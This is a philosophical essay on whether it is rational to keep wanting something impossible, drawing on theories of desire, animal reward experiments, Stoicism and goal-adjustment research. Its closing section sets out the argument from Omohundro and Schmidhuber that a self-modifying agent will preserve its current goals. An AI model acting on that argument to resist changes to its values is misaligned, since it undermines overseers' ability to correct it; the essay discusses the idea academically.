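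Schroeder describes a desire as a way the brain is organised, so that representations of the desired thing would contribute to a reward signal *if* they occurred. It is like a light bulb wired to a switch, whether or not anyone presses it. Juan can therefore have his desire even if his partner never smiles, and Bob can desire a ride he will never have. If a simulation fooled Bob, his brain would represent him as riding a dinosaur and would presumably produce the signal. If he knew it was a simulation, his brain would not represent him that way. The theory thus explains why he turns the simulation down, since he wants the ride, not the signal. The student's desire also fits the theory, because a false proof could fool her.

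The man who wants never to have been born is a harder case, as he was for the pleasure-based theory, because nothing could fool him into thinking he had got his wish. If just thinking about an outcome produced a signal, Bob's brain would reward him for every daydream. According to a review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder treats the pleasure of imagining something as a misrepresentation, in which we seem to sense that more of our desires are coming true than really are. That may be right about an absorbing daydream, but it is less convincing about someone who enjoys a thought while knowing it is only a thought.

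The reviewer raises two further problems for the theory. Schroeder's theory is about lasting desires, but hunger comes and goes, so he says we desire food as a means to keeping blood sugar and similar quantities at their proper levels. The reviewer doubts that this is all a hungry child reaching for a roll wants for its own sake. The dopamine signal is also less specific to reward than the theory suggests. It responds to novelty and uncertainty too, and about 14% of midbrain dopamine neurons fire in response to unpleasant things such as pain.

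### Desire as predicted reward

Pober also identifies desire with something the reward system does, but he picks a different one of its functions. In one of his examples, Marge is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, tries them to be polite and loves them. In another, Homer buys a chocolate bar he adored as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, it seems that Marge wanted frog legs all along and that Homer did not want the chocolate bar. They can reply that Marge wanted something more general, such as food that tastes like chicken, and didn't know that frog legs would provide it. Pober accepts that this explanation is possible, but he thinks it more natural to say that Homer wanted the bar and that Marge came to want frog legs only after tasting them.

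He therefore proposes that to desire something is for one's reward system to predict that it will be rewarding. This prediction is different from a belief. Homer's watering mouth shows that his reward system predicts a reward, whatever he believes about sweets.

Pober's main argument is about timing. In a 1992 experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, monkeys got apple juice for pressing the correct one of two levers when a light blinked. At first their dopamine neurons responded to the juice. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the neurons responded to the light instead, and the juice, now fully expected, produced no extra response. Desires have to move us before we get what we want, so Pober concludes that they must belong to the part of the system that responds to the light, because the part that registers the juice responds too late.

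Bob's case makes this argument more vivid. His reward system has never registered a dinosaur ride, but his desire for one kept him studying physics for years. Schroeder could reply that a standing desire does not have to be active just before an action to help explain it. A monkey responds to the light only because its brain is organised to treat juice as a reward. On this reply, the desire explains the prediction, which in turn explains the action. So the timing shows which activity immediately precedes action, but not which state should be called the desire.

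Pober's theory has its own difficulty with outcomes that never happen. It requires the brain to have already linked the desired thing to a cue that predicts it, and Pober says the system learns such links over repeated trials. If those trials had to involve the thing itself, Bob couldn't want to ride a dinosaur, because he has never ridden one, and nobody could want to see the sea for the first time either. Pober needs to allow people to build predictions from similar experiences, such as riding horses and visiting museums, and nothing in his theory seems to prevent that.

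What the reward system predicts also matters. If it predicts how much reward will come, Bob's prediction should be zero, since he is sure that the ride will never happen. If it predicts how rewarding the ride would be *if* it happened, his prediction can be high. Pober needs the second reading, because on the first, people would stop wanting things whenever they lost hope of getting them. On the second reading, Bob has a standing desire with nothing to trigger it, although a rumour of a working machine in Nevada would do so. The man who wants never to have been born is again the hardest case, because no cue could signal that his desire was about to be satisfied.

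Arpaly and Schroeder had considered a theory like Pober's and rejected it, because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content but differ in what we should do about it. If I believe that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and wake to grey skies, I should drop the belief. If I also wanted sun, I should be sorry, and I should have used a weather machine if I had one. This reply seems fair, and it means that a desire can contain a mistake, as Homer's did, without being a mistaken belief. Bob's reward system may badly overestimate how good the ride would be, since a real one might be frightening, smelly and hard on the back. Unlike Homer, who discovered his mistake in one bite, Bob has no way to find out whether it does.

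### Learning from disappointment

A learning program can correct such a mistake with a very simple rule:

V ← V + 0.1(r − V).

V is the value the program currently assigns to an outcome, and r is the reward it has just received from that outcome. After each trial, the program moves V a tenth of the way towards r. If V starts at 10 and the outcome yields only 4 each time, V is 10 + 0.1(4 − 10), or 9.4, after one trial and about 6.1 after ten, and it keeps falling towards 4.

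Suppose Bob learns by this rule and values both the ride and his attempts to get it at 10. Each attempt brings a reward of 0.

| Number of trials | An outcome that yields 4 | Attempts that yield nothing | A ride that never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9.4 | 9.0 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 6.1 | 3.5 | 10 |

After ten failures, Bob values another attempt at only about 3.5 and will probably spend his evenings on something else. But he still values the ride itself at 10, because he has never received it and so the rule has not adjusted that value. If the value of an attempt is the chance of success multiplied by the value of the ride, his failures have lowered only the chance, from 1 to 0.35.

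This is a plausible account of how someone can give up trying and still want the thing as much as ever. But it means that the ride keeps its high value without having passed any test. The outcome that fell to 6.1 also looked like a 10 before anyone tried it. Bob can get some indirect evidence from his other desires. If the things he longed for as a boy and later got turned out, on average, to be 60% as good as he had expected, he might reasonably mark the ride down from 10 to 6. (Daydreams don't help, because he decides what happens in them.)

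### How desires learn

The rule describes a program, which leaves open whether human desires work the same way. In a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection *The Nature of Desire* (2017), Peter Railton argues that they do in important respects. He describes a young lawyer who badly wants to become a partner in a leading firm, and who gradually stops wanting it as she finds out what that life is like. Railton thinks that the desire itself can learn. On the usual view, only her beliefs have changed, because she always wanted a satisfying life and has learned that a partnership is a poor way to get one.

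On Railton's account, a desire for p starts with a favourable feeling towards the idea of p. This feeling produces both an expectation that p will be satisfying or beneficial and some motivation to bring p about. It then grows or fades according to whether experience exceeds, meets or falls short of the expectation. Railton thinks belief works similarly, with confidence in place of the favourable feeling. He finds support in Hume, who wrote that we often want things out of proportion to their real value, because they are close at hand or because we have grown used to something better. Philosophers usually cite Hume for the view that desires cannot be mistaken.

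A critic of Bob can also draw on Railton's account. Railton remarks that a creature that acted on its desires but never learned from the results would be a danger to itself and others. He extends his account to abstract and impersonal desires only where the person can detect, at least indirectly, a difference between what she imagined and what bringing it about is really like. The donor who buys malaria nets can visit a village and see whether people use them. Bob can ride a camel, and may learn that he dislikes heights, but he can't find out what it would really be like to be there.

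So Bob has less reason than the lawyer to trust his desire. That falls short of showing that the desire is mistaken, and the danger Railton has in mind comes from acting on bad desires, which Bob no longer does. There is also a limit to what experience can correct even when the outcome does arrive. A man who nurses his dying father may find it more miserable than he expected and get nothing out of it. If his wish to be there faded for that reason, we would not usually say that he had learned what his father was worth. Disappointment is a good teacher when we want something for what it will be like, and a much worse one when we want it for someone else's sake. (Someone who can foresee that an experience will change her desires may also want to avoid it, which raises a different question.)

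### When an animal has to taste the change

Experiments on rats give some idea of how much desires depend on experience. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson taught hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then gave some of the rats pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. When the rats could next press the lever, it no longer delivered pellets, so pressing it could teach them nothing new about the pellets. The rats that had come to associate the pellets with illness pressed less than the others.

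*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes experiments in which Balleine and Dickinson had trained thirsty rats to press for sucrose solution in a single session and then made them ill once. Rats that tasted the sucrose again before the test pressed less, while rats that did not taste it again kept pressing as before. The illness seems to have changed how the sucrose would taste to them, but they had to taste it to discover this. Dickinson and Balleine call this discovery incentive learning. These results suggest that the rats trained with pellets did not press less simply because they knew the pellets would make them ill.

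Robert Rescorla then found that rats did less of whatever had earned the spoiled food, even though they hadn't tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues noticed that their own rats had to push open a panel to reach the sucrose after pressing the lever, and that the rats had always pushed the panel less even without a second taste. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel. Perhaps the actions closest to the food change at once, and only earlier actions depend on tasting the food again.

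To test this, they trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one session with sucrose, they made half the rats ill immediately and the other half six hours later, too late for the rats to connect the illness with the sucrose. The next day, neither action earned anything. The rats made ill immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first just as often. In another experiment, they made all the rats ill immediately, then let half of them taste the sucrose again while the rest had water. Tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action but made no difference to the second.

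Experiencing a reward can also strengthen the desire for it. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* describes an experiment on positive incentive learning, in which mice encounter sucrose again in a state that should make it more valuable to them. Even the desire for food when hungry may partly depend on experience. Burton and Balleine (2022) review this research in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* and report that rat pups deprived of food did not look for it unless they had previously eaten while hungry. The same was true of water and thirst.

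A 2025 review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, seems to give a conflicting account. According to the review, the mark of a goal-directed action is that once the goal has lost its value, the animal no longer performs the action, even at its first opportunity. But in the review's main example, the animal loses interest in a food by eating its fill of it, so it has already tasted the food while full, as incentive learning requires.

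These results suggest that a rat's efforts to get a distant reward can lag behind changes in what it would enjoy. If Bob is at all similar, his tastes might have changed since he was a boy while his longing has not, and he might now hate the ride. The comparison is loose, because a person can use imagination and advice where a rat needs a taste, but most people have at some point looked forward for months to something they had already outgrown.

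### Wanting what one has never liked

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) shows that rats can desire something that has never been rewarding, and that this desire can be exactly what they need. Such a desire would look like a malfunction if desires came only from past rewards.

Researchers taught rats that when a particular metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea would follow. The water went straight into the rat's mouth through a tube, because rats will not usually drink it. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar water, and another lever signalled nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

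After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe sodium shortage, which the rats had never experienced, and the next day presented the levers without salt or sugar. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it. They pushed it down over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. They were no keener on the sugar lever than before, and still ignored the lever that had been paired with neither salt nor sugar. Up to that point, the salt had always tasted disgusting to them.

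When the rats tasted the strong salt solution later that day, they licked their lips and paws, as rats do for sweet things, about 40 times as often as before. Once their sodium had returned to normal, the lever lost much of its attraction, again before they had tasted the solution in that state. Robinson and Berridge also examined the brains of other rats for Fos, a protein that neurons make when they have been active. In one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, rats that were short of sodium and saw the lever had 1,700% more Fos than normal rats. A shortage of sodium without the lever had a smaller effect in fewer regions. So the attraction seems to have come from the combination of what the rats had learned and what their bodies now needed.

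The updating rule cannot explain this by itself. Suppose the lever has a value of −10 and salt is now worth 10. One pleasant taste raises the lever's value to −8, and it takes seven tastes to get above zero, but the rats needed none. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates how attractive a cue is each time the animal meets it, using both what the animal has learned and its present condition.

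Theories of learning can accommodate this if they change what the animal stores. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* adjusts the learned value of a cue to the animal's current bodily state. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) adds a measure of how far the body is from its ideal condition to an ordinary learning program. Suppose a rat's ideal sodium level is 100, a squirt of salt water adds 10, and reward is movement towards the ideal. The squirt's reward is −10 if the rat is already at 100, because it takes the rat 10 units too high, but 10 if the rat is at 80, because it takes the rat 10 units closer. A rat that has learned only that the lever means salt can therefore work out the reward from its current sodium level.

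Brain measurements are consistent with this. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that when rats with normal sodium levels tasted salt, their dopamine neurons became less active than usual. When rats short of sodium tasted it, the activity rose higher than it had for sugar.

The result is less surprising than it would be for a desire like Bob's. Rats presumably inherit an appetite for salt that appears when they need it, and these rats already knew the taste. Robinson and Berridge add that the rats' experience with the sugar lever may have helped them to find a metal lever attractive at all. "Wanting", in their sense, is the pull that a cue exerts on an animal. This is narrower than desire in the broad sense, because a person can favour an outcome without feeling any such pull. This distinction probably also explains why these rats changed at once, while Balleine's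 had to taste the sucrose again first. Robinson and Berridge's lever signalled that salt was coming, whereas Balleine's rats had to work a lever or chain to earn their reward.

The experiment is still a clear counterexample to the advice to trust desires that have brought rewards before. A rat that followed that advice would have gone to the sugar lever and stayed away from the salt it needed. So the fact that Bob has never enjoyed a dinosaur ride doesn't show that anything is wrong with wanting one, although the rats' desire, unlike his, came from a bodily need.

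Addiction is a counterexample of the opposite kind. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) separates reward into liking, wanting and learning, which usually occur together but can occur separately. As Railton notes, some addicts still crave a drug that no longer makes them euphoric. Their craving has a long history of reward, and that history is part of what is wrong with it. Arpaly and Schroeder think that addiction makes the reward system overestimate how much reward the drug will bring. They see the extra motivation as an addition to the addict's desire for the drug, and so blame him less for acting on it. On Pober's theory, the inflated prediction is the desire, so the addict really does want the drug that much, and excusing him requires a different argument.

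## Whether to give up a desire because it can only be frustrated

An addict whose drug no longer gives him any pleasure has an obvious reason to want to lose his craving. Some philosophers have thought that anyone who wants what she can't have has much the same reason to want to lose her desire.

1. An unsatisfied desire is painful, or bad in some other way, for the person who has it.
2. A desire for something impossible will never be satisfied.
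3. So if you know that something you want is impossible, it is rational to get rid of the desire.

According to this argument, Bob should stop wanting the dinosaur ride because that would be better for his peace of mind. The argument doesn't depend on his attitudes being incoherent or on dinosaur rides being worthless.

### Epictetus and Descartes

The Stoic philosopher Epictetus, in *The Handbook*, says that our opinions, aims, desires and aversions are within our power, while our bodies, property, reputation and public office are not. Anyone who desires something beyond his power is bound to be disappointed, so Epictetus tells beginners to give up all desire for now. He also advises parents to remind themselves, when they embrace their child, that the child is mortal, so that they will be able to bear it if the child dies.

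Epictetus objects to desiring health and property because they depend on luck or on other people, even though people often do keep them. His advice is therefore less about impossibility than it may seem. By his standard, wanting to ride a dinosaur is no more foolish than wanting to be elected consul.

He asks us not only to give up desires but also to wish for events to happen as they do. Taken literally, this means that a father whose child has died should wish for the death. This is close to the conclusion of Wrenn's puzzle, that a rational person never wants what she believes to be false, and is just as hard to accept.

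Epictetus calls it foolish to wish for your wife, children and friends to live for ever, because you are wishing for things to be in your power when they are not. This misdescribes most people who have the wish. A man who wants his wife never to die wants her to go on living, and may not care whether he or anyone else controls how long she lives.

Descartes, in *Discourse on the Method* (1637), resolves to change his desires rather than the order of the world. Once he has done his best and failed, he will regard success as absolutely impossible for him. He expects this to end the desire, because he thinks the will naturally seeks only what the understanding presents as attainable in some way. He points out that we don't regret not owning China or Mexico, and thinks a sick man could likewise come to want health no more than we now want wings or a body as hard to destroy as diamond. He admits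 that this takes long discipline and repeated meditation.

If Descartes is right about the will, Bob should have stopped wanting the ride when he finished his physics textbook. If Descartes means only that we don't try to get what we think impossible, as Aristotle said of choice, then his maxim would keep Bob out of the garage but wouldn't end his wish for the ride.

### Schopenhauer's argument

Arthur Schopenhauer thought that desire itself leads to suffering, whether or not its object is possible. Billon (2016), in *Irrationality and Happiness*, reconstructs his argument like this:

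1. Unfulfilled desires make us less happy, and if nothing makes up for the loss, our lives will not be happy.
2. All the desires we currently have are unfulfilled.
3. So if we currently have desires, we will be unhappy.

The second premise relies on the idea that a desire disappears once it is satisfied. According to Schopenhauer, we are then bored with the thing we wanted, so getting it doesn't make up for the wait. Billon's example is someone who works for four years on a doctoral thesis and finds that finishing it makes her little or no happier.

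If this argument worked, it would be a reason to give up every desire. Bob's desire for the ride would be worse than his desire for lunch only because it lasts longer, and it would have the advantage of never ending in boredom.

Billon doesn't think it works. The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because some pleasures don't depend on desire at all, such as the pleasure of music that one happens to overhear. The second premise is also false as it stands, since a patient who doesn't know that she has been cured still wants to be cured. (Others have offered the desire to go for a walk as a counterexample, because one can still want to walk while walking. Billon replies that if you wanted a walk and your companion turned back after 32 seconds, you would say that you hadn't got what you wanted.)

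The first premise matters most for Bob, because the case for giving up his desire depends on it too. Billon describes two attitudes that stop an unsatisfied desire from making someone less happy. A person with what he calls an erotic attitude enjoys the thought of getting what she wants, or enjoys pursuing it. Couples who prolong a flirtation do this, and so does someone who enjoys planning a holiday in Japan that he may never take. A person with a mourning attitude has no hope of getting what she wants, but still wants it without being unhappy about lacking it.

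The evidence for mourning attitudes comes from medical studies that Billon cites. In these studies, dialysis patients are in a good mood almost as often as other people and say they are satisfied with their lives, but they also say they would give up almost half their remaining years to have normal kidneys. People with colostomies, whose bowels empty through an opening in the abdomen, report moods much like everyone else's, but on average they would give up almost 15% of their remaining lives to have normal bowels again.

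These are answers to hypothetical questions, so they may reveal a strong preference rather than a constant longing. But a strong preference is still a desire in the broad sense, and not getting what they prefer has apparently not made these people much less happy. So a desire can go unsatisfied without causing much pain.

Another study that Billon cites found that people adapted to a permanent colostomy but not to one that might be reversed. This suggests that hope can make an unsatisfied desire harder to live with. Knowing that a desire will never be satisfied may be what allows someone to be at peace with it, even though, according to the argument from frustration, this is what makes an impossible desire especially bad. Bob may be happier than a man who expects to hear any day that someone has built a working time machine. But one study of one medical condition can't establish this in general,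 and bereaved people often suffer for years from wanting someone back, even though they have no hope.

### Happy but irrational

Billon thinks that people who are happy despite their unsatisfied desires are usually irrational. He revises Schopenhauer's argument so that it applies only to rational people. He argues that it is irrational to keep a desire once it has been satisfied, so all of a rational person's desires are unsatisfied. She will do her best to satisfy the ones she has most reason to satisfy. But people who are fully happy while a desire is unsatisfied don't do their best to satisfy it. So a rational person with desires will not be fully happy. If some of her desires, such as the desire that nobody should starve, demand almost unlimited effort, she will be unhappy.

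The claim about motivation is the most doubtful. Billon supports it with the Yerkes–Dodson law, which says that some anxiety or punishment improves performance, although too much makes people worse at complex tasks. He admits that psychologists have stated the law in many ways and that his claim holds only other things being equal. But a violinist may practise as hard as she can because she loves playing. Billon would probably reply that if she mainly enjoys the playing, she will not put up with what it takes to win a competition. That is true of some musicians, but it is hard to believe of nearly all of them.

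Even if Billon is right, his argument gives Bob no reason to be unhappy. For Billon, doing your best means doing whatever makes the desire most likely to be satisfied. If the chance of the ride is 0 whatever Bob does, he is already doing his best while he sits in the café. He loses no chance of a ride by giving up, unlike a patient who stops looking for a cure that may exist.

Billon calls the desire to square the circle irrational. But he takes desires to be dispositions to act, and counts a desire as irrational if one has decisive reason not to satisfy it. He adds that the mathematician can't be blamed for *liking* the idea of squaring the circle, in the sense that it would please him to do it. Bob's attitude to the ride, now that he has left the garage, is at least partly this kind of liking.

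### Whether wishing is free

In the blog post *It's not absurd to desire the impossible*, Holbo (2009) defends impossible wishes on the ground that wishing is fun and has no downside, so whatever else you wish for, you might as well wish for a pony too. One reader replied that wishing often does have a downside, because it can keep people from acting on other things or from seeing their situation accurately. Another, Tim Wilkinson, suggested that pointless desires might use up mental resources we need to make decisions.

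Each side seems right about some wishes. Wishing for a pony takes only a few seconds, but a man who spends his evenings wishing he had married someone else may neglect his wife and judge her unfairly.

Wilkinson also pointed out that the answer may depend on what we think people should be trying to achieve by having desires. Suppose Bob has twenty desires besides the ride, and fifteen are satisfied.

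| Aim | Without the desire for the ride | With it |
|---|---|---|
| As few unsatisfied desires as possible | 5 unsatisfied | 6 unsatisfied |
| As high a proportion satisfied as possible | 75% | 71% |
| As many satisfied desires as possible | 15 satisfied | 15 satisfied |

Bob should give up the desire if he has either of the first two aims, but neither aim is sensible. The surest way to have no unsatisfied desires is to want nothing. The easiest way to raise the proportion of desires that are satisfied is to acquire a hundred that are certain to come true, such as the desire that the sun rise tomorrow. This works for the third aim too. Counting desires is therefore a poor way to tell whether someone would be better off without one of them.

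It would also be strange to give up a desire just so that it is no longer unsatisfied. Suppose a woman's friend is dying, and a pill would make the woman stop wanting her friend to live. If she took it, she would have one fewer unsatisfied desire, but nothing she cared about would have improved. It would make more sense to take the pill to relieve her pain, but then she would have to weigh it against remedies that leave the desire in place.

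### Good reasons to lose a desire that is not mistaken

If Bob's desire really is making him miserable, he has what Parfit calls a state-given reason to be rid of it. Billon uses one of Parfit's cases to show how little such reasons depend on whether the desire is mistaken. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man has a drug that would make him wildly irrational for a while, and the robber would then see that threats are useless. It is rational for the man to take the drug, but under its influence he may want to wound his children because he loves them, and that desire is irrational. So a desire can be mistaken even if it is useful to have, and it can be harmful to have without being mistaken. If a grieving mother took a pill that stopped her wanting her son back, many people would understand, but she would not have discovered that his life wasn't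 worth wanting.

How strong Bob's reason is depends on how much the desire hurts, how hard it would be to lose and what else he would lose with it. Suppose that regret about the ride costs him 5 units of happiness a year and daydreaming about it gives him 3. Losing the desire would then gain him 2 a year, and if the meditation that Descartes recommends cost him 10 units of effort, he would break even after five years. But if he also lost his interest in fossils, worth 4 a year, he would be 2 worse off every year. (Whether he has a reason to protect his present values for their own sake is a separate question.)

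### Evidence on giving up goals

Psychologists have studied the related question of whether people are better off if they can let go of goals they can't reach. Carsten Wrosch and colleagues distinguish the ability to give up a goal from the ability to take up a new one. According to *Individual differences in goal adjustment* (2024), Wrosch's theory is that giving up spares people further failures and frees their resources for other things, while new goals give their lives meaning. Much of the research uses Wrosch's Goal Adjustment Scale, a questionnaire in which people report how they usually respond when they have to stop pursuing a goal.

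*A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes of goal adjustment* (Riddell and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,421 results from 235 studies. The table gives some of the average correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1. Distress includes depression, anxiety and stress.

| Tendency | Correlation with well-being | Correlation with distress |
|---|---|---|
| Letting go of goals | −0.03 (not statistically significant) | −0.12 |
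| Taking up new goals | 0.26 | −0.21 |
| Being flexible about goals in general | 0.33 | −0.27 |

People who let go more easily are therefore slightly less distressed, but they are not noticeably happier. Among 18,569 people, the correlation between letting go and distress was −0.12, which means that differences in letting go account for only about 1.4% of the differences in distress. Taking up new goals is more strongly linked to well-being, accounting for about 6.5% of the differences in it. An earlier meta-analysis of 7,241 people, which Riddell and colleagues cite, found a similar pattern: well-being had a correlation of 0.08 with letting go and 0.19 with taking up new goals.

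A correlation can't show that letting go makes people feel better, because people who are less depressed may find it easier to let go. Only about 36% of the studies followed people over time or ran an experiment. In those studies, the correlation between letting go and distress was still −0.12. This gives the theory some support, but following people over time doesn't rule out other causes. Riddell and colleagues rate the evidence as low to moderate in quality because so many studies measured everything at a single point in time, results varied widely, and journals may have published positive findings more readily.

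They also found that people who let go of goals tended to have worse physical and social functioning, with a correlation of 0.16. This link did not appear in the longitudinal and experimental studies, and it may exist only because illness forces people to give up goals. In an article from Curtin University, Riddell said the next task is to find out when people should persist and when they should change course.

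Most of this research is about pursuing goals, which is different from wanting things. *Scientific American* reports Wrosch's view that letting go means withdrawing both effort and commitment. Bob has stopped working on the machine and doesn't plan to start again, so he has already escaped the repeated failures and got his evenings back. It isn't clear what more he would gain by no longer wanting the ride.

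The difference between giving up and ceasing to want appears even in simple tasks. *You have to let go sometimes* (2022) describes an experiment with unsolvable anagrams. Participants who were optimistic and felt in control of their lives gave up sooner if they could turn to another task. They may well have gone on wishing they could solve the anagrams.

It matters much more when a mother accepts that no treatment can save her daughter and turns from seeking a cure to keeping the girl comfortable. Changing her goal may be wise, but nobody would expect her to stop wanting her daughter to live. *Regoaling* (2014), a paper about how parents of seriously ill children change their goals for medical care, warns that the evidence for the benefits of new goals is mixed. Some studies have linked taking up new goals with more distress.

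Riddell and colleagues report that several psychologists think people suffer if they stop trying to reach a goal but stay attached to it, which seems to count against Bob. The dialysis patients seem to be a counterexample, since most of them can do little to get healthy kidneys and still want them badly. Perhaps "attached" means being unable to stop thinking about the goal, or still feeling committed to it. If so, the psychologists may be right, and Bob should try to stop brooding. He could do that and keep his desire, since he would still take the next flight to Nevada if someone built a time machine there.

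### Sour grapes

Theobald et al. (2025), in *How much do people revise their goals*, reviewed 28 studies and found that people generally lower their goals after failure and raise them after success. The larger the gap between goal and performance, the more people tended to change their goals, with a correlation of 0.51. Lowering a goal after failure is usually sensible. A runner who misses a four-hour marathon by forty minutes should probably aim for four and a half hours next time. But she could also convince herself that fast times are not worth having.

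Jon Elster calls this kind of change adaptive preference formation. His example is the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster uses the fable to criticize utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. They would have to say that keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm, since he thinks they are sour anyway. Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen worry similarly about people in poor countries who have learned not to want education or political rights. If we judge their situation only by what they want, we may conclude that nothing needs to change.

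Elster contrasts the fox with someone who knows what is out of reach and deliberately shapes her desires to fit. He calls this character planning and does not find it objectionable in the same way. He says the fox's process tends to downgrade what is unavailable, often more than necessary, while planning tends to make people value what is available more highly. But these are only tendencies, and Colburn (2011) argues in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that Elster never finds a principled way to tell the two apart.

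One suggestion is that the fox's change is unconscious and the planner's is conscious. But most of our desires, including those for food and sleep, arise unconsciously, and there is usually nothing wrong with them. Another suggestion is that the planner is guided by preferences about which preferences to have, whereas the fox is controlled by his drives. Colburn answers with Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman who grew up believing that wives should obey. She wants to have only obedient desires, so she unconsciously suppresses her desire not to wash the dishes. She is guided by a preference about which preferences to have, but she doesn't seem self-directed.

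Colburn's own test is whether the change has an explanation that the person *must* be unaware of. The fox's change does, because he could hardly keep thinking the grapes are sour if he admitted he thinks so only because he can't reach them. By contrast, you may not notice that you want a sandwich because you skipped breakfast, but you would still want it if you did. A planner can also say openly why her desires changed.

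Luc Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, instead considers how the new preference fits with the person's other preferences. On his account, character planning leaves someone with coherent preferences, while sour grapes does not. As Colburn explains it, the fox changes his mind about these grapes without reconsidering what he likes about grapes in general. He still prefers ripe, sweet grapes to most other food, and he has no reason to rank this bunch lower. Someone changes her reasons as well as her ranking if she decides, after some thought, that she cares less about sweet things and ranks grapes lower along with cake and honey.

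This criterion covers the fox, but it might miss someone whose related preferences have changed too. A girl might learn that her country doesn't allow women to be pilots, and gradually lose interest in aircraft, travel and everything else connected with flying. Her preferences would then fit together perfectly, though she might be horrified to learn what produced them. David Zimmerman (2003), in *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building*, stresses the importance of whether the person's own values guide the change. Colburn cites Zimmerman's complaint that Bovens overlooks some important kinds of adaptation.

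Donald Bruckner is more sympathetic to adaptation. *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences people form in response to their options are fully rational, and that the test is whether the person would endorse them on reflection. A man who can't afford to travel and comes to love the hills near his home need not be deceiving himself. This seems right, and it would be absurd to require him to find out whether he would have loved them if he had been rich. But the obedient wife might endorse her preferences too, so it matters what the person has to reflect on. If they have to consider honestly how the preference arose, Bruckner's test comes close to Colburn's.

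### Resigning oneself without self-deception

The fox wrongly decides that the grapes are sour. He could have avoided this mistake by walking away and admitting that they looked delicious, or even by losing his appetite for them. His is a case of sour grapes because he changed his opinion of the grapes after learning only how high they hung. Someone who resigns herself wisely gives up trying, and perhaps wanting, without inventing a fault in the thing she can't have.

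This difference matters in practice when the obstacle might disappear. If someone leans a ladder against the vine, the fox may not bother to climb it, and he may have taught his cubs that grapes taste bad. A fox who had only given up hope would climb it. The ladder is an imperfect test, though, because the man who learned to love his local hills may turn down a free trip to the Alps without deceiving himself about the Alps.

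People can also deceive themselves deliberately, and about whether something is possible rather than whether it is worth having. Descartes proposes to regard whatever he has failed to get as absolutely impossible. He does this openly, so it isn't sour grapes in Elster's sense, but it may still leave him with a false belief. A sick man who trains himself to think of health as no more possible than having wings may stop asking whether there is a new treatment. The advice is safest for desires like Bob's, where the thing really is impossible.

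Nobody is ever going to reach the Cretaceous, so deciding that dinosaurs are dull would do Bob little practical harm, but he would still be forming an opinion without evidence.

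## Whether present values should be protected from change

Suppose Bob avoids the fox's mistake. He still thinks a dinosaur ride would be wonderful, and he still wants one even though he accepts that he will never have it. The person who made up Bob's story challenged anyone who responds like this to say what makes this goal better than all the others Bob could adopt, apart from the fact that he already has it. And if that is a good enough reason to keep a goal, they asked, does he wish he had committed himself in the same way to the goals he had as a toddler?

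Few people would say that present values should be protected from change. At two, Bob may have wanted above all to carry a blue blanket everywhere and never to eat anything green. If he had found a way to fix those wants for life, he would still care about little except the blanket. The adult Bob is glad this didn't happen, but an older Bob may be equally glad that the adult didn't fix his own wants. The question is difficult because there is a good argument that the two-year-old should have fixed his wants if he could.

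### Why an agent would keep its values

The argument comes from the study of idealised agents that can rewrite their own programs. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that an intelligent agent will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still pursues them. Jürgen Schmidhuber reached a similar conclusion about what he calls a Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. Hibbard quotes his remark that such a machine must first prove that a new utility function is "useful according to the present utility function". The reasoning goes roughly like this:

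1. An agent chooses between its options by its present values.
2. Changing those values is one of its options.
3. A future self with different values would usually do less to serve the present ones.
4. So the agent will usually choose to keep its present values.

Suppose a woman who runs an animal shelter could take a pill that would make her care only about opera. She will find homes for another 500 animals if she doesn't take it, and for none if she does. By her present values, she should refuse.

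The third step has exceptions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) mentions an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then make deals with it. For example, a selfish trader might gain 8 from a deal by cheating and 5 by dealing honestly. If his customers can tell whether he is willing to cheat, nobody will deal with him while he is, so he gains nothing. Becoming honest then serves his selfish values. This is an exception to the conclusion that agents keep their values, although his present values are still his reason for changing.

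The argument applies to the toddler as much as to the adult, since growing up made him stop caring about the blanket he valued. But it gives the adult no reason to wish that the toddler had fixed his values, because the adult judges by his present values. Bob can therefore consistently protect the values he has now and be glad that he didn't protect the ones he had at two. However, the argument supports protecting any values, so it can't show that Bob's present ones are better than the toddler's.

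Real toddlers also have wants that give them a reason to change. A two-year-old who wants to be like his big sister can't get his wish if he stays two. Similarly, an adult who wants to treat people well, and suspects he is wrong about what this involves, has a present reason to let some of his other values change.

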